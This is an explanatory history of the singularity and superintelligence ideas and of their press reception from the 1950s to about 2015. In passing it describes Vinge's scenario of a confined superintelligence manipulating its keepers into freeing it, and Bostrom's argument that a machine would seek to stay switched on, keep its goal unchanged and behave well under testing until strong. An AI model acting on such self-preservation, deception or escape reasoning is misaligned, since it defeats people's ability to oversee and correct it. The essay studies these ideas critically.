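# How the press and the public have received the ideas of the singularity and superintelligence

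## What are the singularity and superintelligence, and what would count as mainstream acceptance?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which superintelligent machines make technological change too fast to predict or control. A superintelligence is an artificial mind that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed both ideas since the 1950s. Most newspaper readers came across them after 2000, at first in magazine profiles of futurists and in recent years in front-page stories and reports of diplomacy.

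A few other terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, a step below superintelligence. One way to get from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines starts a rapid chain of self-improvement. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

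### Origins, 1951 to 2005

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's suggestion that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and notes that he admitted people would still feel humbled. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a bleaker remark Turing made that year, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

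The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam about the accelerating progress of technology. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death in 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing how this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as when one divides a constant by a number that shrinks towards zero. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in that sentence, and he did not record which of the two men chose the word. Later writers have usually credited von Neumann.

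I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism. In an IBM lecture, Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he described an "explosion" that would begin once a machine could design a better machine. It might end in utopia or in extermination, he thought, and the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That is the alignment problem in six words. Six years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its lasting form. It runs like this:

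1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

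The first three steps are nearly true by definition, though a machine that outdoes any single engineer might still fall short of an industry employing thousands of them. The argument depends mainly on step four. If the first doubling of machine ability takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times (two years, one year, six months and so on) add up to four years, by which point ability would in theory have no upper limit. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, because the easy improvements were made first, ability keeps growing but there is no explosion. Good's premises do not establish which of these would happen, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

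In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out two sentences, the proviso about docility and the paper's opening. The opening said that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote during the Cold War and hoped such a machine would save humanity. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat later obtained, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

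Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected it to consist of "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He conceded that his remarks might strike some readers as fanciful, but he thought them "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction novels, then applied Ulam's word, "singularity", to the mechanism Good had described. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He set out the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center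 co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

For Vinge the superhuman mind was the whole point. Without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. With it, people would have to throw away their models of the future, since they cannot predict what a mind much better than their own will do. He also split superintelligence in two. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind running very fast, while a "strongly" superhuman one thinks in ways that speed alone could never reach. (A dog's mind at high speed, he remarked, would probably not arrive at human insight in a thousand years.)

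Vinge worried about even the weak kind of superintelligence. He compared confining it to locking you in a house under masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. In a year of your time they would do about half a minute of thinking, and over several years you would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would not help much either, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the unrestricted model. He listed human extinction among the possible results. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, for instance if brains turned out to be far more powerful computers than most researchers supposed.

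The inventor Ray Kurzweil came to the same word through a different argument. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) proposes a general rule about evolution, in which he includes technology. Each stage of progress produces tools that speed up the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. As a technology gets cheaper, people put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate again. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors must, and then another method takes over.

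Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, ranked by speed per thousand dollars. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. From such data he concluded that the overall rate of technical progress doubles each decade, so the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. After ten doublings the rate is 1,024 times higher, and counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives a total of 20,460 years. (Counting continuously gives closer to 15,000.) But a chart of computer prices is weak evidence for a law covering all technology, and nothing guarantees that a new method will appear each time an old one fails.

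Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a general audience. He defined the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and said it would culminate in a merger of people with their technology. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and dated the Singularity to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, traces the 2045 date largely to trends in computer hardware. Kurzweil's book has a chapter on dangers, but its press release promoted his ideas as "overwhelmingly optimistic".

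Between Kurzweil's essay and his book, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom provided terms for discussing the danger. *Existential Risks* classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. It used "existential" for the worst class, in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom, who would publish the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, argued that humanity cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first error.

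He gave superintelligence a single paragraph in his list of ways the world could end suddenly. He ordered the list roughly by probability, and superintelligence came fourth, after malicious nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might unknowingly be living. In his example, the makers of a superintelligence ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator. This kills the person who asked, though the machine has no malice.

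### Three claims under one name

By 2005, a journalist who looked up "the singularity" could find at least three different forecasts. Believers had noticed the confusion too, and in 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, sorted the ideas into three schools on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk, names a founder for each: Kurzweil for accelerating change, Vinge for the "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict, and Good for the intelligence explosion. Yet *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the same institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "intelligence explosion" and "the Singularity" as two names for one thing, citing Kurzweil and Vinge together, and moves directly to discussing catastrophe.

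Press coverage is easier to follow with a slightly different division, because it separates the claims by what a reporter would have to check. An invented headline illustrates each kind.

The headline "Inventor expects people to merge with computers by 2045" would describe Kurzweil's claim that progress is exponential and that people will join with their machines. The evidence is long-run trends in computing and any devices that can already connect to a brain. Nobody needs to act on the claim immediately, and an editor could fairly run the story as a profile of an unusual man.

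**"AI lab's software designs its own successor in half the time."** This headline reflects Good's claim that self-improving AI will take off suddenly. A reporter would want to know how much of the work the software did and whether the next round went even faster. How suddenly AI takes off depends on what the machines have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software, which has the shortest delays, from loops that also need better chip designs or new chip factories, with factories taking the longest to build.

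**"Scientists warn that AI could escape control and kill everyone."** The third claim, Bostrom's and in part Vinge's, is about what such a machine would do. The relevant evidence is how well people can give AI systems the goals they intend, and stop the systems when that fails. If the claim is true, there is something for governments to do about it, so it is a political story in a way the other two need not be.

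A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Kurzweil expected smooth growth that would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. In 1965, Good believed in the intelligence explosion and hoped it would save mankind. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly over decades may still fear that people will eventually lose control of it. Evidence against one claim therefore often leaves the others unaffected. If the price of computing stopped falling tomorrow, Kurzweil's forecast would be much weaker, but Bostrom's warning about a badly instructed machine would be almost as strong as before. A headline such as "Singularity will wipe out humanity by 2045, says futurist" would misreport both men by attaching Kurzweil's date to Bostrom's danger.

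### Four yardsticks for acceptance

In 1993, Vinge predicted that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while, but that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event drew closer. Testing that prediction requires a definition of acceptance. Here it means that the idea is taken seriously. Newspapers take many ideas seriously without endorsing them, and an idea can reach the front page and still be wrong. Four signs of acceptance can be observed.

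One sign of mainstream acceptance is which desk publishes the story. Large news organisations divide their staff by subject, and the same claim can appear as a feature, book review or blog post, or as business, political or front-page news. Journalists on different desks ask different questions. A features writer will want to know what sort of person believes the claim, while a political reporter will ask what the government plans to do. A move from features, reviews and blogs to business, political or front-page news shows that the idea has gained standing, but not that the coverage is better. A long magazine profile may well explain Good's argument better than a short front-page item.

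Whom reporters quote matters as much. When the idea is at the fringe, a story relies on a believer, perhaps with one sceptical professor for balance. Nearer the mainstream, reporters also quote company heads, ministers, AI researchers with no ties to the believers, and critics who have studied the claim. Because company heads have money at stake, quoting them is better evidence that the subject is prominent than that it is credible.

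Acceptance also shows in tone, which can be curious, mocking or serious. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on the magazine's blog network, mixes all three. The interviewer opened by professing astonishment at "smart people who believe things I find preposterous" and compared Yudkowsky to a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The subheading puts Yudkowsky's job title in quotation marks and calls his vision "idiosyncratic", but the interviewer gave him space to explain it. Serious treatment can be thoroughly hostile, but detailed criticism still shows more acceptance than mockery does. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and, after examining their assumptions one at a time, judged many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated.

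The last yardstick is whether officials respond. They may repeat a warning, as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did when she spoke of the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. They may also reject a proposal. Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill on safety testing for advanced AI, which the state's governor vetoed. Both responses count because someone with power had to take a position. This yardstick is the least independent of the four. News tends to reflect the range of opinion among officials and other elites, a pattern scholars call indexing, so a minister's speech can change which news desk covers the subject, who is quoted and the tone of the coverage within a day.

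## How did the press treat the singularity between 2000 and 2013?

In April 2000, the technology magazine *Wired* put Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" on its cover. Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might leave humanity with no future, and he wanted researchers to abandon the most dangerous lines of work. He was hard to dismiss because he had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that July that the article was getting a lot of "buzz" and that Joy had repeated his worries on CNN. In October, Dixon (2000) was still explaining the controversy in *Our Technological Future*, with a subtitle that posed a choice between Star Trek and Terminator.

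Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote a long reply to this way of thinking. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accused many of his colleagues of holding an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. He posted the essay in November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate, and it appeared in *Wired* in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*.

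Lanier described two versions of Joy's fear. In one, computers match the human brain by about 2020, learn to improve and reproduce themselves, and push humanity aside. In the other, people stay in charge of the machines, and a single madman uses them to design an epidemic. Lanier thought both versions relied too heavily on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power at a given price doubles every year or two. He recalled that ten years earlier, a program took about an hour to index the files on his laptop. By 2000 his laptop was far faster, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

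He gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work of solving it. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, which created bottlenecks. Programmers in a hurry kept adding new code on top of old. If that pattern held, faster chips alone would never produce a mind. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save our species just as the robots were about to consume it. But he allowed that "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements" might change this.

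Reporters enjoyed the contrast between Lanier's earlier visions and his later doubts. *Artificial Stupidity*, by Cave, profiled him as a former "media darling" who had soured on futuristic visions. Kurzweil replied to Lanier on Edge in *One Half an Argument*, thanking him for having a hopeful other half to his manifesto and adding that it was not always clear that Joy had one. At the start of the period, then, danger drew the press to the story, although intelligent machines were only one of Joy's three dangers.

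### Kurzweil's book and its reviewers

*The Singularity Is Near* shifted the discussion to living forever. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* quotes warm lines from the Boston Globe, the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times. It also quotes Janet Maslin, who called the book "startling in scope and bravado" in The New York Times, though "bravado" is not clearly a compliment. Because publishers choose favorable lines, these quotes are good evidence that the big American papers reviewed the book, but weak evidence of what they thought of it.

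The Los Angeles Times later ran a much colder review from the Financial Times, titled *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The reviewer admired Kurzweil's grasp of technology but compared him to a religious evangelist. The main objection was that society adopts new inventions very slowly, and that many never reach ordinary life because nobody invests in them or wants them. The review ended by calling the whole idea "singularly unhelpful". The only doom-mongers it mentioned were those who warned of overpopulation and mass unemployment, and it agreed with Kurzweil against them. It did not mention the possibility that superintelligent machines might kill people.

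In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005), a specialist, liked the book but complained that Kurzweil described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, with possible defences, and did not do the same for AI.

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional society of engineers, published a special issue on the singularity. Its editors recruited neuroscientists, an economist, a philosopher, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, most of whom had no public position on the idea, and gave Vinge the last word. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, was scathing. His claim that a journalist could dispute Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life "because we all know it's wrong" was not an argument, but he also made the stronger point that believers always predict the singularity will come just soon enough to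 save themselves.

The contributors disagreed with Kurzweil less than the introduction suggests. Zorpette reported that Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious. They doubted that a human mind could be uploaded into a computer, especially in time for anyone now alive. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), the philosopher among the contributors, was blunter and called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong.

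Zorpette also complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He thought editors could run singularity stories while losing less self-respect than they would over UFO stories, because the believers had impressive careers, though usually in fields other than biology. This is one editor's impression and not based on a count of articles, but it suggests that the science press was giving the singularity some favorable coverage.

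### Front page and business page, 2009 and 2010

The New York Times ran a front-page report by John Markoff, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", on 26 July 2009. It covered a meeting that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, had held in February at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story", though he granted that the panel included many reasonable people, several of whom he knew.

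In August the organisers published their own account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that had examined these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. Markoff's headline alone gave nearly the opposite impression, because it featured a worry that most of the panel rejected. The panel did have some worries, though, and Markoff wrote his article before the report came out.

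The organisers' report gave the panel's overall view, but at least one panellist disagreed with it. David McAllester told Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. He expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself and repeat the process, which he called the AI chain reaction. Fortnow did not believe this, because he thought people reason in ways that no computer ever will.

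Press attention had helped bring about the panel that newspapers then covered. The AAAI listed media discussion and public anxiety among its reasons for convening it, and Horvitz and Selman mention Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film as sources of a sense of urgency among non-experts.

Eleven months later Ashlee Vance wrote about the same idea at much greater length for the front of the paper's Sunday business section. He focused on Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded at a NASA research centre in California. Executives and investors paid to hear about coming technologies there, and a ten-week course cost $25,000. Peter Diamandis, who ran a foundation that offers prizes for inventions, told students that he aimed to live for 700 years, and when they chuckled he said he was serious. A former astronaut described using a home robot to collect his pizza from the delivery driver,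 which works about a third of the time.

Commentators disagreed about a two-page New York Times article on the singularity. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* found it "fairly respectful" and treated its appearance in the Times as news in itself. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan called it an enormous puff piece for a cult. The New Atlantis more or less agreed with Horgan and thought the article notable mainly for where it ran, adding that people at a futurist conference at Harvard kept bringing it up just because it was in the Times. In *The New York Times explained*, Ismael (2010), writing for the school featured in the article, called it accurate but too narrow to convey the school's aim of solving global problems.

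The disagreement makes sense if Vance mostly let his subjects talk, since a neutral report of a man planning to live for 700 years will seem fair to sympathetic readers and gullible to hostile ones. The critics did have a solid complaint about sourcing. Horgan singles out one sceptic from the article, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who held that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Horgan, himself a critic of the singularity, thought Huebner sounded as "kooky" as Kurzweil. Vance could have found a stronger opponent in almost any member of the Asilomar panel.

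### Radio and the cover of Time, 2011

On 11 January 2011, National Public Radio's evening programme *All Things Considered* broadcast a short segment about a different part of the movement, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The programme interviewed Yudkowsky and others from the institute, whose central concern was how to make a superintelligence safe. The segment's title, "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", came from Good's argument. When arundelo linked to the segment on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, one supporter called it more pessimistic than other coverage, though not unrealistically so, and counted it as progress.

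The most prominent piece of the period was Lev Grossman's cover story in Time (2011). The Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* records the headline on the issue of 21 February as "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman wrote that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" and deserved sober evaluation. He admitted that super-intelligent immortal cyborgs set off an "intellectual gag reflex" and asked readers to suppress it if they could.

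Grossman explained Kurzweil's charts of computing power per thousand dollars and the steps from faster computers to machines that design their successors. He quoted the biologist Dennis Bray, one of the few dissenters at the movement's 2010 conference, on the point that a living cell can adopt many more states than an electronic component. He also described the conference as a blend of Davos and a UFO convention, and mentioned the android in the corner. He reported that Kurzweil was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day in the hope of staying alive until the singularity, and wanted to bring his dead father back to life.

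Grossman mentioned extinction in one sentence near the beginning of his article, as the last in a list of possibilities. Much later, in a single paragraph, he conceded that nobody can know what a highly advanced AI would choose to do, mentioned the Singularity Institute's aim of making AI "friendly", and observed that bringing a superior life form into your own environment is a basic Darwinian mistake. He gave several times as much space to anti-ageing research. He also quoted Good's 1965 argument but stopped just before the proviso about docility, the same omission that Barrat complained of. Grossman's article was probably the most widely read account of the argument up to then.

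### Was it a religion?

By 2011 writers routinely compared the singularity to religion. *The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog The Dish, quotes Horgan's contribution to the IEEE issue, where he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that at the rapture Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. In the science fiction magazine Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse", the point at which people run out of imaginary ways to improve human life.

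The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, the faithful feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a perfect one to replace it soon, where they will live in glorified bodies. In the modern version, the old world is flawed because bodies are slow and die, and a computer takes the place of the glorified body.

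The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil's followers closely. They expected an end to death within their own lifetimes, and Kurzweil expected a resurrection as well. They called themselves Singularitarians and held an annual gathering that Horgan called a revival meeting. Critics also saw fear of death behind Kurzweil's timetable for the singularity. In the magazine profile *I, Robot*, a colleague who would not be named said Kurzweil was having the most public midlife crisis of any man in history.

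It fits the other claims much less well. Good's intelligence explosion promises nobody eternal life. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator kills believers and unbelievers alike, so there is no reward for having seen it coming. Even Zorpette noted that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". The expected cause is also ordinary engineering, which outsiders can check, and Kurzweil put dates on his forecasts, which prudent prophets avoid. (They may be less checkable than they look. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complained that most of them had so many loopholes that they bordered on the unfalsifiable.)

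The resemblance is a reason to discount the believers' own confidence in the forecast. If somebody badly wants an event to happen before he dies, his opinion that it will is poor evidence, so Zorpette's point about convenient dates is fair. But the discount applies only to such opinions. The accuracy of a chart of computer prices, and the soundness of an inference from it, don't depend on whether the person using it fears death. Wishful thinking is also a strange explanation for a forecast of human extinction, though people can enjoy believing in doom too.

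Horgan used the comparison best when he answered a narrow point in the Times, which had implied that an idea with so many accomplished believers must deserve respect. He replied that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He was right, but by the same reasoning, the believers' resemblance to a congregation cannot show that their claim is false. Horgan seems to have known this, because his article then turns to evidence. He argued that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that decoding the human genome had so far done little for medicine.

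### Paul Allen's objection and Kurzweil's answer

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves developed that point about complexity into a full argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near," written for MIT Technology Review. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs it, the argument starts, like Lanier's, from the point that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software in three ways: by reaching a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

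Their main idea was a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons. Under Kurzweil's law, each discovery speeds up the next, but in a science with a complexity brake, each discovery also uncovers new work, so progress can slow even while the instruments improve exponentially. Copying a brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let you simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

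MIT Technology Review gave Kurzweil space to reply within about a week. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began by saying that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on, since he cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. This objection does not answer Allen's argument about the "complexity brake".

Kurzweil had an answer to the problem of complexity, which Horgan had quoted the year before. He argued that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to only about 50 million bytes, roughly the size of ten pop songs. He concluded that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks. Together, the two figures imply an apparent complexity of about 5 million billion bytes. He told Time that he was not underestimating biology and that the objectors were underestimating exponential growth.

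The genome figure puts a rough limit on the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not on how hard the brain is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. The 50 million bytes also leave out the living cell in which the genome works and the body that grows up and learns. Allen and Greaves made the stronger case about the brain. Kurzweil told Time that people would reverse-engineer it by the mid-2020s, and they did not.

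The rest of their argument has held up less well. Developers built the AI systems that now write and converse by training large artificial neural networks, without a detailed theory of the brain. That is the third of the three approaches, building something from scratch, which a slowdown in neuroscience affects least. Nobody can yet judge which side is right about the date itself, 2045. The exchange is still the best coverage from this period for a reader who wanted to know whether the forecast was right, because both sides argued about a mechanism and hardly mentioned immortality.

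### Plenty of coverage, little alarm

Before ChatGPT, the press had already given the singularity kinds of coverage that most academic theories never get. Between July 2009 and February 2011, the idea appeared on the front page of The New York Times, on two pages of its business section, in a national radio segment and on the cover of Time.

Nearly all of this coverage was features, book reviews, essays and blogs rather than news reporting. Vance's report ran in a business section but was in substance a feature about a school and its customers. The clear exception was Markoff's front-page story, which was prompted by a meeting of mainstream AI researchers, most of whom doubted the idea. When the press covered believers on their own, it wrote profiles.

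The press quoted Kurzweil more than anyone else. He had a book, a film, a school and a gift for quotable numbers, and he enjoyed debating critics. Among his opponents, Bray, Brooks and Allen were excellent, and Huebner was the weakest. The tone was mostly curious, with jokes. There was also plenty of mockery, some of which may have made other editors wary, but much of the sharpest mocked fellow journalists for being too polite.

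Governments rarely featured in press coverage of the singularity in this period. Officials knew of Kurzweil and his ideas, since NASA housed Singularity University and the US Army had him on a science advisory group. But none of the stories were about a minister or legislator taking a position on superintelligence, and political reporters had nothing to cover.

The press covered the singularity as a curious movement that promised immortality. Tenner (2011), in *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, noted that Kurzweil's book was still drawing media attention six years after it came out, and The New York Review of Books discussed the book as an argument that immortality was about to become feasible. Joy had written entirely about danger in 2000, but after 2005 the press gave it only an occasional paragraph, apart from Markoff's headline and the NPR segment.

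Reporters were not solely to blame for that. Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and researchers found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". A journalist who called a leading AI laboratory that year to check Good's argument would probably have been told that other concerns were more pressing. By 2014 a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

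## How did superintelligence become a subject for serious news between 2014 and 2022?

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to "solve intelligence", for about $650 million. In *Life 3.0*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017) recalls touring DeepMind's offices just afterwards and feeling that the company might really succeed. That spring he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. About thirty people met at his house in March and agreed that their first big goal was to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested starting with an op-ed. Stephen Hawking agreed to sign it, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

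According to Tegmark, The New York Times and "many other U.S. newspapers" rejected the piece. He posted it in April on his blog at the Huffington Post, whose founder, Arianna Huffington, put it at the top of the front page. The Independent in London ran it on 1 May under a headline that named only Hawking.

Both versions drew on *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a researcher whose mind ends up inside a computer. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, began by warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, which the film made tempting, would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, and that such a machine could then improve itself in the way Good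 had described. AI's effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all. They wrote that the world was treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had replied only that they would leave the lights on. They also complained that little serious research went on outside four non-profit institutes. One of these was Tegmark's own, though his author's note did not mention the connection.

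In The Atlantic that May, James Hamblin joked that Hawking could publish an article that mentioned Johnny Depp and warned of a threat to humanity, and not many people would really care. He guessed that the article had run a second time because it got so little attention the first time. Tegmark, however, remembers the article as the trigger for a wave of coverage that lasted the rest of the year.

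Some people noticed at once. Wei had quoted the piece by 22 April in a personal blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, and the trade magazine Electronic Design reported the Independent version in *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. But this is a small response to a warning of human extinction from a scientist as famous as Hawking, so Hamblin was probably right about the first few weeks. Wide coverage came later in the year, and it had at least two other causes, a book and Elon Musk.

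### Bostrom's book

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. It took up the step that Good had left open, which is whether a self-improving machine would improve slowly or explosively. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula divides optimization power by recalcitrance to give the rate at which a system's intelligence grows. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. While people do all the work, optimization power grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, optimization power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. For the doublings to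 come faster and faster, as in an intelligence explosion, improvements must get easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he had no measurements of recalcitrance.

In the rest of the book, Bostrom considered what such a machine would do. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be wise or kind. Whatever its goal, some intermediate aims would usually help, such as staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. His best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which eventually seeks to use the atoms in people's bodies. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a weak machine has good reason to behave well until it is strong. People would therefore need to solve the control problem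 before building the machine. This part of the argument requires only that someone could give a very capable system a bad goal. The urgency of the problem depends much more on the takeoff, for which the book's evidence was weakest.

Reviewers took Bostrom's book seriously, and it became a New York Times best-seller. The Economist found much of it speculative but thought the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking, even if it was remote. The philosopher John Searle rejected the argument in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, only processes that we choose to describe in those terms, so they cannot want to harm us. Tegmark answers objections of this kind by saying that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would be comforted by the thought that machines can't really have goals. His answer seems right, since Bostrom's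 argument is about how machines behave and doesn't require them to have an inner life.

Bostrom wrote in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and he filled the text with words like "might" and "possibly". *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile 2020 essay in Current Affairs, argued that these qualifiers protected him from criticism and that frightened readers soon forgot them. The essay still credited him with making the intelligence explosion respectable in academic and popular debate. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he thought he had achieved the first of his three aims for the book, which was to get the problem much more attention. The others were to break the problem into parts that academics could study and to give people a more realistic picture of the future.

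### Famous people's asides

On 2 August 2014 Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he spoke at MIT for an hour about space exploration. At the end a student asked about AI, and Musk's answer included the words "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". According to Tegmark, who was there, most of the media reported only that phrase.

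Hawking gave his most quoted warning, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in a BBC interview in December 2014, while answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. Bill Gates voiced concern the following month in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades after that. Tegmark complained that anyone who knew Gates's view only from a British tabloid might think he believed superintelligence was imminent.

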